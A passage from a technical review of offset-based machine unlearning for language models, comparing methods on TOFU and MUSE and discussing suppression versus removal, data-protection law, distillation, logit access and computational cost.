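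- Memorization combines four measures of how much the model still holds of the forget set: the truth ratio, the probability of a reworded answer, how much of an answer it needs before it completes the rest, and how many of the answer's exact tokens it predicts. A high score means more forgetting.
- Privacy combines four membership tests of the kind MUSE uses, judged against the retrained model.
- Utility combines TOFU's model utility with the fluency of answers to questions about the forget set. The target model scores 1.00 on it, so the figures can be read as a share of the target's utility.

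The fluency score covers answers about forgotten authors, which TOFU's model utility does not measure. With the harmonic mean, a method that answers those questions in gibberish now scores lower.

Dorna and colleagues also tested the metrics. They trained 30 models on the forget-set facts in various formats and 30 without them, then checked how well each metric separated the two groups. Membership tests separated them well, but were unreliable after small changes to an unlearned model, such as rounding its weights to four bits, which should not bring back any knowledge. The privacy score is therefore the least reliable part of the aggregate, at least for the fine-tuned models in that study.

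Dorna and colleagues ranked eight fine-tuning methods. SimNPO, a variant of NPO that adjusts for the length of the answer, came first at 0.53, compared with 0.58 for the retrained model. NPO scored only 0.15 and gradient difference 0.009, both because of very low privacy scores. Each method got 27 tuning runs, but Dorna and colleagues did not use privacy to choose the settings, because a developer would need a retrained model to measure it. They also warn that other ways of combining the scores produce very different rankings.

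### Divergence Decoding on TOFU

Merchant and Levy used this framework to compare Divergence Decoding with twelve other methods on the 10% split. The target model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and the auxiliary models were Llama 3.2 models with 1 billion parameters each. The table shows selected results. RMU is a fine-tuning method that scrambles the model's internal representation of forget-set text.

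| Method | Aggregate | Memorization | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Retrained model | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Divergence Decoding, rank (k = 20) | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Divergence Decoding, linear (α = 1.5) | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| NPO | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| RMU | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Gradient difference | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
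| Gradient ascent | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| ULD | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| δ-Unlearning | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.13 |

The linear version has the most impressive result in the table. Its aggregate score equals the retrained model's, and each of its three component scores is within 0.03 of the retrained model's. It uses the same formula as UCD, so this is in effect a second test of that formula by a different team, on newer models and with auxiliaries that are much smaller relative to the target.

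The rank version's higher aggregate doesn't make it better than the retrained model, because the memorization score keeps rising as a model forgets more, even past the retrained model's level. The retrained model scores 0.53 because a model that was never trained on text about an author can still predict parts of an answer, such as its grammar and the words repeated from the question. The rank version scores 0.80, so it makes the true answers less likely than the retrained model does. Its lower privacy score is another sign of this. With the retrained model's memorization score and its own other two scores, its aggregate would be 0.72, below the linear version's.

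A developer who only wants to block copyrighted passages may not mind this. For the bank's test, the linear version is the better choice even though its aggregate score is lower.

The fine-tuning methods do much better here than in the tests by Dorna and colleagues. Gradient difference scores 0.64 instead of 0.009, and NPO, at 0.67, is now ahead of SimNPO, at 0.59. The models probably differ, but tuning seems to explain a good part of the change. Merchant and Levy searched over learning rates and up to ten epochs, and settled on mild settings, such as three epochs of gradient ascent at a low learning rate, that stopped the unlearning before the model collapsed. If they chose those settings by the full aggregate score, they used a retrained model, which no developer would have.

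### How much depends on the strength?

The privacy score also affected the choice of α. With one-billion-parameter auxiliary models, the aggregate score peaks at α = 1.5, where the privacy score is close to its maximum. Without the privacy score, the best values of α would have been around 3.4.

| α, one-billion auxiliaries | Aggregate | Memorization | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
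| 1.0 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| 1.3 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 2.0 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 3.0 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| 4.0 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.82 |

At α = 1, which adds the unscaled difference between the auxiliary models, the linear version scores 0.59, below NPO and even gradient ascent. From α = 1.3 upwards, it beats every fine-tuning method in the comparison, and its aggregate score hardly changes. The method is easy to tune in the sense that a developer who chose α without a retrained model and settled on 3.4 would still get 0.76.

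But the model's behaviour changes a lot while the aggregate stays flat. Between 1.3 and 4.0, the memorization score rises from the retrained model's level to far above it, while privacy and utility decline. The developer can be fairly sure of a good aggregate, but has no simple way to find the one setting that imitates a retrained model.

When the auxiliaries grow from one billion to three billion parameters, the best α falls to 1.2. The α at which memorization matches the retrained model's 0.53 also falls, from 1.3 to between 1.0 and 1.1. Both changes are consistent with proportional shifts, where the one-billion pair's shift is about two-thirds the size of the target's and the three-billion pair's is about five-sixths. This is an inference from the best settings, since Merchant and Levy didn't measure the shifts, and their MUSE results on questions suggest the opposite.

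The rank version is less predictable. With one-billion auxiliaries, its memorization score is 0.80 at k = 20, 0.63 at 50, 0.85 at 100 and 0.67 at 200, even though banning more tokens should not make a model remember more. The three-billion auxiliaries produce the same pattern, so it is unlikely to be noise. Merchant and Levy don't explain it, but one possible cause is that the substitute score banned tokens receive in the tests changes with k. Until someone explains the pattern, the peak of 0.85 at k = 20 is hard to rely on for other data.

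### Why do δ-Unlearning and ULD fall so far?

In this comparison, ULD keeps 42% of the model's utility, whereas it kept all of it in Ji and colleagues' tests. δ-Unlearning with gradient ascent keeps 13%, down from more than three-quarters in Huang and colleagues' tests.

The new fluency score could explain much of this. Neither of the original papers counted gibberish about the forgotten authors against a method's utility. If ULD again kept its full model utility, a fluency score of about 0.27 on the forget questions would bring its combined score down to 0.42. For δ-Unlearning, a model utility of 0.78 and a fluency of 0.07 would give 0.13. Merchant and Levy don't report the two scores separately, so these numbers only show that the old and new results could both be right. Nonsense output is a plausible failure for both methods, since ULD relies on a filter to prevent it and δ-Unlearning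 can be trained with an unbounded loss.

The models also differ, and settings that worked on Llama 2 don't necessarily work on Llama 3.1. δ-Unlearning's memorization score of 0.78 is far above the retrained model's, which suggests that it was trained for too long or at too high a learning rate. Huang and colleagues had tuned their own system to avoid this.

Merchant and Levy also don't make clear exactly what they tested. For δ-Unlearning, they give a learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁶ but no objective, although the method's behaviour depends heavily on the objective. For ULD, they give only a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻³. They don't mention the paraphrases and wrong answers, without which ULD lost its lead in Ji and colleagues' own tests.

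Two other rows are a reason for caution. LUNAR, which redirects a model's internal activations, has the same four scores as the untouched target model. GUARD, which uses a classifier to detect forget-set questions and restricts the output, matches the target on everything except utility, which is somewhat lower. Evidently neither method removed anything in this setup. Both may be that weak, but a faulty or badly tuned implementation would produce the same scores, and researchers have less reason to put effort into a rival's method than into their own.

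I would therefore read the bottom of this table as evidence that δ-Unlearning and ULD are hard to set up well, not as a measurement of the best they can do. That difficulty is still a disadvantage compared with Linear Divergence Decoding, which needed only ordinary training and one number to adjust.

### Copied text and repeated requests

Divergence Decoding's lead is smaller on MUSE, where Merchant and Levy report results as a distance from the retrained model, with the target model at 100%. Their method is only marginally better than the strongest alternatives on questions about the news articles, and worse than them at preventing verbatim copying.

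Their explanation is that copying is an easier problem. The test passages come straight from the training text, so a filter that recognises the text can do very well, whereas TOFU's longer questions require a system to work out what they are about. An offset has an advantage on these questions because its auxiliaries are themselves language models. Two results fit this account. The trigram auxiliaries succeed on copied passages but fail on TOFU, and the rank version is better against copying on MUSE, while the linear version is slightly better on questions.

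Merchant and Levy also repeated MUSE's tests with larger forget sets and successive requests. They changed the measure to cover both the original forget set and the retain set, because a method might bring back the first deleted text while removing the fourth. Divergence Decoding performed well, but so did every fine-tuning method except gradient difference, and the differences among them were within the margin of error. Merchant and Levy nevertheless cite these tests as evidence that repeated requests are a challenge for traditional unlearning. Their data support that only for gradient difference, so an offset has no demonstrated advantage in handling repeated requests.

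### What if there is no clean small model?

The best results above all depend on a small model that has never seen the forget set, and such a model is easy to get on these benchmarks. On TOFU, Merchant and Levy used ready-made auxiliary models from OpenUnlearning, which in effect gave them a small model retrained without the forget set.

This doesn't work for famous books, which is why Suriyakumar and colleagues skipped the Books task. Lee and colleagues had solved the problem at one model size by starting from ICLM-7B, whose pretraining data excludes the Harry Potter novels. That provides a proper target and retrained model, but an offset also needs a clean model smaller than the target.

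The benchmarks also favour offset unlearning in how the models learn the forget set. In TOFU and MUSE News, the target learns it through a short round of fine-tuning, and the contaminated auxiliary learns it from the same texts in much the same way, so the two models' shifts are likely to be similar. In a real case, the target may have learned a fact during pretraining from dozens of differently worded pages, while the auxiliary learns it from the few passages the developer has collected.

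Suriyakumar and colleagues respond with a fallback that uses a model unlearned by fine-tuning as the clean auxiliary. On TOFU, this balanced forgetting and utility better than the fine-tuning method alone. They state that it helps on all three of their tasks while maintaining utility, but their figures for MUSE News are less favourable.

| Model | Verbatim memory | Knowledge of forget set | Knowledge of retain set | Privacy leakage |
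|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 20.99 | 38.08 | 46.15 | 0 |
| NPO with L(retain), alone | 1.02 | 28.78 | 34.27 | 64.58 |
| UCD with NPO as the clean model | 1.41 | 25.53 | 28.09 | 63.91 |
| UCS with NPO as the clean model | 3.00 | 36.11 | 39.27 | 59.84 |

UCD lowered knowledge of the retained articles by six points and moved knowledge of the forget set further from the retrained model's level. UCS did better than UCD and improved on NPO alone in every column, presumably because it ignores the tokens that the approximate model favours and so passes on fewer of that model's faults. But UCS's privacy leakage stayed near 60, and its verbatim score was far below the retrained model's. The overshoot in the fine-tuned model carried over into the combined system.

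So the reply is partly right. An offset can improve a decent fine-tuning method but not a bad one. Suriyakumar and colleagues found no meaningful gain when they started from gradient ascent or gradient difference. The test is also easier than the real problem, because its small model had learned the forget set in a recent fine-tuning run, which is probably easier to undo than learning from pretraining. So the benchmark results are a fair guide for a newly published article or a company's internal documents, but not for a well-known novel.

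The target models are also fairly old. Merchant and Levy used Llama 3.1, from 2024, and Suriyakumar and colleagues used Llama 2, from 2023. Both models were built to answer directly. A reasoning model first writes a long series of intermediate steps, and the offset would have to correct all of them, because a fact the model was meant to forget can appear in the reasoning and influence an answer that never mentions it.

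## Is the content removed or only kept out of the output?

An offset only keeps the content out of the output. The target model's weights don't change, so they still hold whatever the model learned from the forget set. If the developer runs the target model without the offset, for example in a second product or on a batch of documents, it gives the forgotten answers as it did before. Ren and colleagues make a similar point about LoRA, which also freezes the original weights and so can't erase anything from them, whatever loss the developer uses.

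### Text, probabilities and weights

How much this matters depends on what other people can see of the system.

In the earlier genre example, an offset of the right strength lowered the probability of "geology" from 90% to the retrained model's 20%. For someone who asks that question and sees only the reply, as most chatbot users do, this is as good as retraining. But the user can also reword the question, and the auxiliaries may not have learned the new wording. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model unlearned by gradient ascent hallucinated when asked a full question but answered correctly when given only part of it. In another, specially optimised prompts recovered 54% of the forgotten knowledge. Both experiments used fine-tuned models, but auxiliaries trained on a limited set of wordings could have the same weakness.

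Some services also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens. If the service returns the target model's probabilities from before the correction, the offset hides nothing. If it returns the corrected probabilities, the user still learns more than the text reveals. At α = 1 in the example, greedy decoding always answers "mythology", but the user can see that "geology" has a probability of 36%, against 38% for "mythology". Hiding content from these users therefore takes a more accurate offset than stopping the model from writing it. The linear version of Divergence Decoding comes close to that accuracy on TOFU, where its privacy score nearly matched the retrained model's. The rank version gives banned tokens a probability of exactly zero. A retrained model would not do that to a plausible word, so users may be able to infer from the zeros what the developer wanted to hide.

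Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) show in *Breaking the Gold Standard* that someone with access to a model from both before and after unlearning can expose more of the removed data than someone with only the earlier version, even when the developer has retrained the model without that data.

The offset gives no protection against anyone who holds the target model's weights, including a thief or a careless employee, because that person can run the model without the auxiliaries. A developer who has published a model's weights can't use an offset to suppress content in other people's copies. By contrast, copies of a fine-tuned model keep the changes from fine-tuning, although those changes may be shallow.

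### What the auxiliary models keep

Huang and colleagues claim that the developer doesn't need to store any sensitive information once δ-Unlearning is complete. They judge that gradient ascent, relabelling and δ-Unlearning all meet their privacy criterion, and that unlearning by prompt doesn't.

The claim is true only of the texts, which the developer can delete after training. The system's target model can still reproduce what it learned from them.

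The frozen auxiliary may also be able to reproduce the content. Huang and colleagues explain that the large model learned the invented authors through fine-tuning, but they don't say whether the small chat model behind both auxiliaries did too. The method works either way, since two identical copies give an offset of zero whatever they have learned. The frozen copy had learned the forget set if the researchers fine-tuned the chat model on TOFU first, but not if they used it as Meta released it. With a real Wikipedia article, the text may well have been in the small model's original training data.

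The trained copy is harder to classify because learning to avoid the forget-set answers requires it to distinguish them from other answers. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) make this argument about output filters in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. A filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has probably learned from pictures of Spiderman, so he may remain in the system even after a developer removes him from the image model.

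There is some evidence that gradient ascent works this way. Ren and colleagues describe an analysis of a model's internal representations of TOFU-style questions about forgotten authors, retained authors and authors the model had never seen. After unlearning, the questions about forgotten authors formed a cluster far from the other two groups. If the model had forgotten these authors, it should have represented the questions about them much like those about unseen authors. Instead, it seems to recognise the forgotten authors and produce answers that imitate ignorance. The trainable copy in δ-Unlearning probably learns something similar when the developer trains it with gradient ascent.

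The other three methods store more of the content, because each keeps using an auxiliary model trained on the forget set. ULD's assistant has even memorised the facts in several wordings.

In the trigram version of Divergence Decoding, the contaminated auxiliary consists of counts of short word sequences from the forget set. Merchant and Levy recommend this version for copyright and right-to-be-forgotten requests because it stops verbatim copying with almost no downside. But anyone who obtained the counts could probably piece together much of a short article from them. The developer would then have responded to the private individual's erasure request by creating a new and fairly readable record of the text.

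Repeated unlearning requests add to the problem. Ren and colleagues discuss one way to avoid accumulating damage, which is to unlearn all the forget data again with each new request. The developer would then have to keep the texts from every request.

### Does suppression count as unlearning?

Bogen and colleagues separate two goals that researchers call unlearning. Removal eliminates the effect of particular training data on the model, which in practice means training a new model without that data or using a procedure with the same guarantee. Suppression makes certain content less likely to appear in the output, by changing either the model or the system around it. An offset changes the system, as an output filter does. Bogen and colleagues say suppression methods arguably have nothing to do with unlearning and are more like alignment, the training that makes a model behave acceptably.

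Ren and colleagues classify methods by what their developers intend, and they list δ-Unlearning and ULD as suppression. Suriyakumar and colleagues, who developed UCD, don't claim that it does more than suppress content. They point out that a common definition of successful unlearning requires the updated weights to match those of a retrained model, which makes no sense for a method that produces no new weights. They also warn that UCD could raise accountability concerns if someone misrepresents it as "permanent data deletion", and that it shouldn't replace broader rules for managing data.

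Merchant and Levy argue on practical grounds that many uses don't require changing the weights, and that changing them harms the model's utility. Their best example is the bank's test of decisions before the 2008 crisis. The bank runs the model itself and cares only about its predictions, and nobody is trying to extract knowledge of the crisis from the weights. They also propose using an offset to reduce toxic text, with the contaminated auxiliary model trained on toxic content. Only the output matters in that case too.

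The argument is weaker for right-to-be-forgotten requests, which the paper also lists, because an offset doesn't delete anything. Someone who asks for deletion may care about what the developer holds as well as what the chatbot writes.

Copyright is somewhere in between. Bogen and colleagues explain that US courts can treat copies made during training differently from copies in the output. In the most similar past cases, courts accepted intermediate copies as fair use, a defence that allows some uses without the copyright holder's permission. They are less likely to accept an output that is substantially similar to the original work. An offset acts on the output, where the legal risk seems greater. But it works by changing the probabilities of particular tokens, and substantial similarity is a subjective judgement that no formula captures, so a model could avoid every sentence of a novel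 and still reproduce too much of a scene.

### Removal has limits too

Retraining a model without the forget set doesn't guarantee that the content will stay out of its output. Bogen and colleagues note that a model retrained without a particular phone number has still learned what phone numbers look like and might generate that one anyway. They also imagine a user who gives a retrained model some public details about a person. The model combines those details with what it learned from the records of similar people and reveals something true about the person's health.

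In such cases, a strong offset can make an answer less likely than it would be from a retrained model, which could still produce it by chance. Someone who only wants the answer to stop appearing might therefore prefer the offset.

The gradient-based methods developers would use instead of an offset may not remove the content either. They change the weights, but Ren and colleagues find no theory that guarantees the data's influence is gone and no direct evidence that it is. In several studies they review, fine-tuning an unlearned model on a small amount of related but harmless text brought the forgotten knowledge back. In another experiment, a model given a question about forgotten data alongside an ordinary question failed to answer the ordinary one too. This fits the idea that the model has learned to recognise forgotten material and stop answering. So developers often have to choose between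 suppressing content inside the weights and suppressing it outside them. Suppression outside the weights is easier to reverse, which helps when a removal request turns out to be mistaken but also makes it trivial for anyone with the weights to bypass.

### What does data-protection law require?

The right to erasure in Article 17 has exceptions, such as for legal obligations and some research. Bogen and colleagues say it is still debatable whether the right covers trained models as well as training data, though machine learning researchers often assume it does. They think it would probably be an extreme reading of the law to require deleting a whole model at one person's request when the model also learned from the data of thousands of others.

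Data-protection authorities have taken different positions on whether a model contains personal data. In a July 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models don't store personal data, so people's rights concern a system's inputs and outputs rather than the model itself. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, was more cautious. Its Opinion 28/2024, from December 2024, concluded that a model trained on personal data can't be assumed to be anonymous and that authorities should decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data directly from it or obtain the data through queries, taking into account all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

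On Hamburg's view, an offset might be an adequate response to the private individual because it corrects the output, but on the Board's view it helps only with queries. If the target model has memorised the article, someone with access to the weights could still extract it, so the developer would have trouble using the offset to argue that the model is anonymous. The contaminated auxiliary would also have to be anonymous, which is unlikely given its training. A model that isn't anonymous would fall under data-protection law, though the developer wouldn't automatically have to delete it.

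Bogen and colleagues think that methods without a guarantee of removal would probably not satisfy a law that explicitly required the removal of training data. In other cases, suppression might be enough, and that could depend on whether the content appears in ordinary use or only under unusual, adversarial prompting. There was little commercial practice to learn from in 2025, when Ren and colleagues knew of no product that claimed to use unlearning.

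### Training the correction into the weights

A developer can try to answer these objections through distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate the output distribution of another model or system (the teacher). Here the teacher is the offset system, and the student starts as a copy of the target model. Once the student produces the corrected probabilities by itself, the developer can delete the auxiliaries and the original target model. Anyone who then copies the student's weights also copies the correction.

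The idea is older than the four offset methods. In *Who's Harry Potter* (2023), Eldan and Russinovich compared the original model with a copy trained further on the novels, and used the differences to choose more generic continuations. They also replaced distinctive names with ordinary ones, then fine-tuned the original model on the result.

UNDIAL (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) finds the correction without a second model. Its teacher is the original model with the logit of the actual next token lowered by a fixed amount at each position in the forget set. This is arithmetically the same as raising every other logit by that amount, which Ji and colleagues tried in one of their fine-tuning runs.

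Subtracting a fixed amount from logits affects grammar as much as facts. Suppose the next word is "the", with a probability of 95%. Subtracting 3 from its logit cuts this to about 49%, although a retrained model would still predict "the". A developer can limit the change to selected tokens, but this requires deciding which tokens to include. Divergence Decoding mostly avoids this problem because the logits of its two auxiliary models nearly cancel on such words.

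Merchant and Levy distil the linear version of Divergence Decoding by minimizing

T² × KL(softmax(student logits ÷ T) ‖ softmax(corrected logits ÷ T))

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence described earlier. The temperature T is a constant. Values above 1 flatten both distributions, so less likely tokens count for more, and the factor T² compensates for the smaller gradients that result. In the genre example with α = 1 and T = 1, the loss at the token for the genre starts at about 0.64. It reaches zero when the student gives 36%, 38% and 26% to the three genres.

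Training uses only the forget set, with no separate loss to protect other knowledge. The table shows results on TOFU's 10% split, with the same scores as the earlier comparison.

| Method | Aggregate | Memorization | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Linear offset | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Distilled offset | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
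| UNDIAL | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 1.07 |

The distilled model scores slightly lower on all three components but still beats every fine-tuning method in the comparison, the best of which scored 0.67. As Merchant and Levy say, it recovers most of the linear offset's improvement when measured from the untouched target model's score of 0.02, but it keeps only about half of the offset's lead over the best fine-tuning methods.

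UNDIAL has the highest utility in the table, but its privacy score of 0.43 is barely above the target model's 0.38, so membership tests could still detect that the model had trained on the forget set. Its best run used ten epochs, the most Merchant and Levy tried, so more training might have helped.

On TOFU, the distilled offset beat the earlier methods at most of the temperatures and learning rates tested. Good settings were harder to find on MUSE, although the distilled model again beat earlier methods on questions about the news articles.

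### Does distillation remove the content?

Merchant and Levy calculated the gradient of the distillation loss for each layer of the target model, without updating any weights, to see which layers distillation would change. The gradients were largest in the middle layers, where earlier research suggests that models store factual associations. They conclude that distillation would change more than the final layers.

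This is modest evidence of removal. A large gradient shows that small changes to a layer's weights would strongly affect the loss at the start of training, but it doesn't show what the layer contains at the end. Gradients were also measured only for distillation, so other objectives might produce the same pattern, including ones that only suppress the content. Ren and colleagues cite experiments in which unlearning worked equally well when researchers changed randomly chosen parts of a model, which makes the location of the changes hard to interpret.

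The student's starting point may matter more. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Bruce Lee, Addie Foote and colleagues used a teacher model that had never learned an unwanted ability. They trained one student from a model that already had the ability and another from random weights. The first student learned to imitate the teacher's outputs but quickly regained the ability when they trained it further, so matching the outputs didn't mean that its weights had lost the ability. The student that started from random weights was much slower to acquire the ability.

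The student in Divergence Decoding starts as the target model, so it may well retain content that its outputs no longer show. A student with random weights would avoid this problem, but it would have to learn everything else from the teacher, which would take far more text than the forget set and much of the compute that unlearning is meant to save. As a compromise, Lee, Foote and colleagues suggest partly scrambling the student's weights with random noise before distillation. More noise makes the unwanted ability harder to recover but requires more training to restore the student's other abilities.

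### Asking the same question many times

Many tests of unlearning use greedy decoding, but real systems often sample, so a user who repeats a question may get a different answer. In November 2025, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues introduced Leak@k, a test that samples k answers to each question about the forget set and measures how much the most revealing one discloses. They found that models that seemed to have forgotten the content under greedy decoding often revealed it when sampled repeatedly.

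The arithmetic shows why. If each answer reveals the fact with probability p, the chance that at least one of k answers does is

1 − (1 − p)^k

In the genre example, the offset at α = 1 leaves geology with a probability of 36%, so at least one of five samples will include it 89% of the time. At α = 2, geology has a probability of 3%, and the chance of seeing it in five samples falls to 14%. But the retrained model gives geology a probability of 20%, so it will also produce it within five samples 67% of the time. A leak in this test is therefore evidence that the content remains only if it happens more often than in a retrained model. This comparison is especially important when the answer is easy to guess.

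Merchant and Levy applied Leak@k to Divergence Decoding on TOFU. The distilled version matched the retrained model, and they describe the linear and rank versions as competitive. These results are encouraging for developers whose users see only text, because they suggest that the correction doesn't depend on greedy decoding. Merchant and Levy also take the results as a sign that distillation does more than make a brittle surface correction.

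The linear offset also scored well on Leak@k in the same results, even though its target model still holds everything it learned from the forget set. A good Leak@k score therefore can't show whether distillation has removed anything.

A better test would train the distilled model further on related text and measure how quickly the forgotten answers return. Merchant and Levy don't report such a test. It would need to compare the results with those of a model retrained without the forgotten content and then given the same further training, because a strong enough intervention can itself create the answers. Ren and colleagues describe this problem with one family of attacks, which can make a model output facts it never learned by optimising its internal input values until it produces the desired text.

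## What does it take to run an offset?

To run an offset, a developer needs access to the target model's logits, as well as small models that score the same tokens. Running the small models adds computation to every answer.

### Who can read the logits?

Huang and colleagues present δ-Unlearning as a method for "black-box" models, meaning models whose logits the developer can read in full but whose weights the developer can't see. Suriyakumar and colleagues call this "gray-box" access, which is clearer because it distinguishes these models from some commercial services that return only text. Huang and colleagues list as a limitation that providers had begun to restrict full access to logits.

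The documentation of the main commercial services confirms this. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* describes an option that returns the log-probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. Support for such options varies between models, especially the newer reasoning models. Google Cloud documents a similar list, and LangChain, a software library for working with such services, gives its length as 1 to 20 tokens. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software but ignores any request for token probabilities. Merchant and Levy needed token probabilities to score some generated images, and used GPT-4o-mini because the newer GPT-5-nano doesn't provide them.

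An outside customer could still build a crude offset from the scores of the top 20 tokens, which usually hold most of the probability. The customer could run two auxiliary models, correct those 20 scores and choose a token. But the service would then have to continue the answer from that token, so a 300-token answer would take 300 requests.

OpenAI's interface also accepts a logit bias, a number from −100 to 100 that the service adds to a chosen token's logit before sampling. This is the same operation as an offset, except that the bias stays fixed for the whole answer. In the earlier genre example, the offset at α = 1 amounts to adding −1.39 to the logit of "geology" and 1.39 to those of "mythology" and "history". A customer could send those three numbers as biases, but the penalty on "geology" would also apply to a later sentence about rock formations. To avoid this, the customer would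 have to request one token at a time and set new biases for each.

Training δ-Unlearning through such an interface would be even harder. Its loss depends on the target model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position in the forget-set answers. OpenAI's option returns probabilities for at most 20 tokens per position, and only for text the model generates.

The provider, which usually receives the removal requests, can read and change every logit. But it also has the weights, so it doesn't need a method that works without them, and neither does anyone who downloads an open-weight model. Few people have full logits but no weights, so δ-Unlearning's ability to work without weights matters less in practice than its developers suggest. Merchant and Levy propose offsets as guardrails for "API locked" models, but with the interfaces described here, only the provider could add one properly.

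### Can the models have different vocabularies?

The software adds the offset to the target's logits entry by entry, so each entry must refer to the same token in all the models. Ji and colleagues meet this requirement by building ULD's assistant from the target's layers. Models of the same family often share a vocabulary, as the Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models in the TOFU comparison do. Those from different families usually split text differently, so a word that is one token in one model may be two in another.

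Merchant and Levy wrote software that maps the auxiliary model's vocabulary to the target model's. Before any text is generated, it converts each auxiliary token to text and looks for the same text among the target's tokens. If there is no exact match, it shortens the text from the end until it finds one. It also applies the auxiliary token's offset to longer target tokens that begin with the same letters, so the offset for "abcd" also applies to "abcde" and "abcdef". The software builds this map only once, so using it adds almost no computation to each step.

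The map can spread a correction too widely. If the auxiliary models have a single token for "geology" but the target model splits the word into "geo" and "logy", the penalty falls on "geo", which also begins "geography" and "geometry".

Merchant and Levy tested the bridge on TOFU, keeping the 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the target and using auxiliaries of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters from three other model families.

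| Auxiliaries | Version | Aggregate | Memorization | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (same family) | Linear | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Llama (same family) | Rank | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| OLMo | Linear | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| OLMo | Rank | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Gemma | Linear | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Gemma | Rank | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
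| Qwen | Linear | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Qwen | Rank | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.79 |

The TOFU scores don't support their description of these results as close to the same-family baseline and competitive with other unlearning methods. The best of the six scored 0.59, below gradient ascent at 0.63 and NPO at 0.67. Utility fell to between 0.41 and 0.79, so the offset lost much of its main advantage, which is that it does little damage.

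The bridge may not be the only cause. Models from other families have different training data, so the shift that the forget set causes in their predictions may be less similar to the target's. The best α for the linear version rose from 1.5 to between 2.4 and 3.0, which suggests a weaker match. To separate the two causes, researchers could test auxiliaries from another family that use the target's vocabulary.

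For now, a developer should look for small models from the target's family. This restriction makes it harder to find a clean auxiliary model, because a small model old enough to be clean may also use an older vocabulary.

### How much more computation does it need?

A language model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to process one token, a multiplication and an addition. A target with N parameters therefore needs about 2N operations, and two auxiliaries with n parameters each need another 4n. The relative increase is

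4n ÷ 2N = 2n ÷ N

| Method | Target | Each auxiliary | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ-Unlearning and UCD, Llama 2 | 13 billion | 7 billion | 108% |
| Divergence Decoding, Llama 3 | 8 billion | 3 billion | 75% |
| UCD, Llama 2 | 70 billion | 13 billion | 37% |
| Divergence Decoding, Llama 3 | 8 billion | 1 billion | 25% |
| δ-Unlearning, Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 0.5 billion | 14% |

The main experiments on δ-Unlearning and UCD thus used systems that need more than twice the computation of the target alone. Larger auxiliaries don't always improve results enough to justify the extra computation. On TOFU, the three-billion-parameter pair tripled the extra computation but raised the best aggregate score of linear Divergence Decoding only from 0.78 to 0.79, which is within the margin of error. Merchant and Levy saw a larger gain on MUSE when they doubled the size of the auxiliaries.

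ULD runs only one assistant, so the increase is the assistant's size divided by the target's, or n ÷ N. Ji and colleagues report an assistant of 1.1 billion parameters, which would add about 16% to a target of 6.7 billion. But the assistant consists of 8 of the target's 32 layers, and a quarter of the target would be closer to 1.7 billion parameters, an increase of 25%. With trigram auxiliaries, the increase is almost zero.

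Merchant and Levy checked the formula on servers with eight Nvidia H100 or B200 processors. They timed more than 1,200 combinations of models, with vocabularies from about 33,000 to 262,000 tokens, and found that processor time rose roughly as predicted. They included only combinations in which the two auxiliaries together were no larger than the target, so a 13-billion-parameter target with two 7-billion-parameter auxiliaries would fall just outside the range.

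### Do users have to wait longer?

The auxiliary models add computation, but they don't have to add much delay. If they run on their own processors, they can score the next token at the same time as the target model. Smaller auxiliaries normally finish first, so the main added delay comes from moving the logits between processors and combining them.

In Merchant and Levy's measurements, this usually made generation less than 0.1% slower. For targets under 20 billion parameters with the largest vocabulary, the slowdown was about 0.2% to 0.5%. A larger vocabulary means more numbers to move at each step, and a small target takes less time per token, so the same delay takes up a larger share of the total time.

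These figures assume that the developer has spare processors. If all three models take turns on one processor, the delay should be closer to the extra computation, which is about 25% for an 8-billion-parameter target with two one-billion-parameter auxiliaries. The developer can share the auxiliaries among several copies of the target, as Merchant and Levy did. With 25% extra computation, one processor running both auxiliaries could roughly keep up with four running the target.

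Merchant and Levy call their test conditions "production-like". The papers on the four methods report only experiments, so there are no published figures on how an offset performs under the uneven traffic of a real service.

### Memory for a 70-billion-parameter model

Suriyakumar and colleagues list the minimum hardware they needed for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 target. An L40S-class card like theirs has 48 gigabytes of memory, and an H200 has 141.

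| Method | To train | To run |
|---|---|---|
| UCD | 2 L40s | 4 H200s |
| Gradient ascent | 8 H200s | 1 H200 |
| Gradient difference | More than 8 H200s | 1 H200 |
| NPO | More than 8 H200s | 1 H200 |

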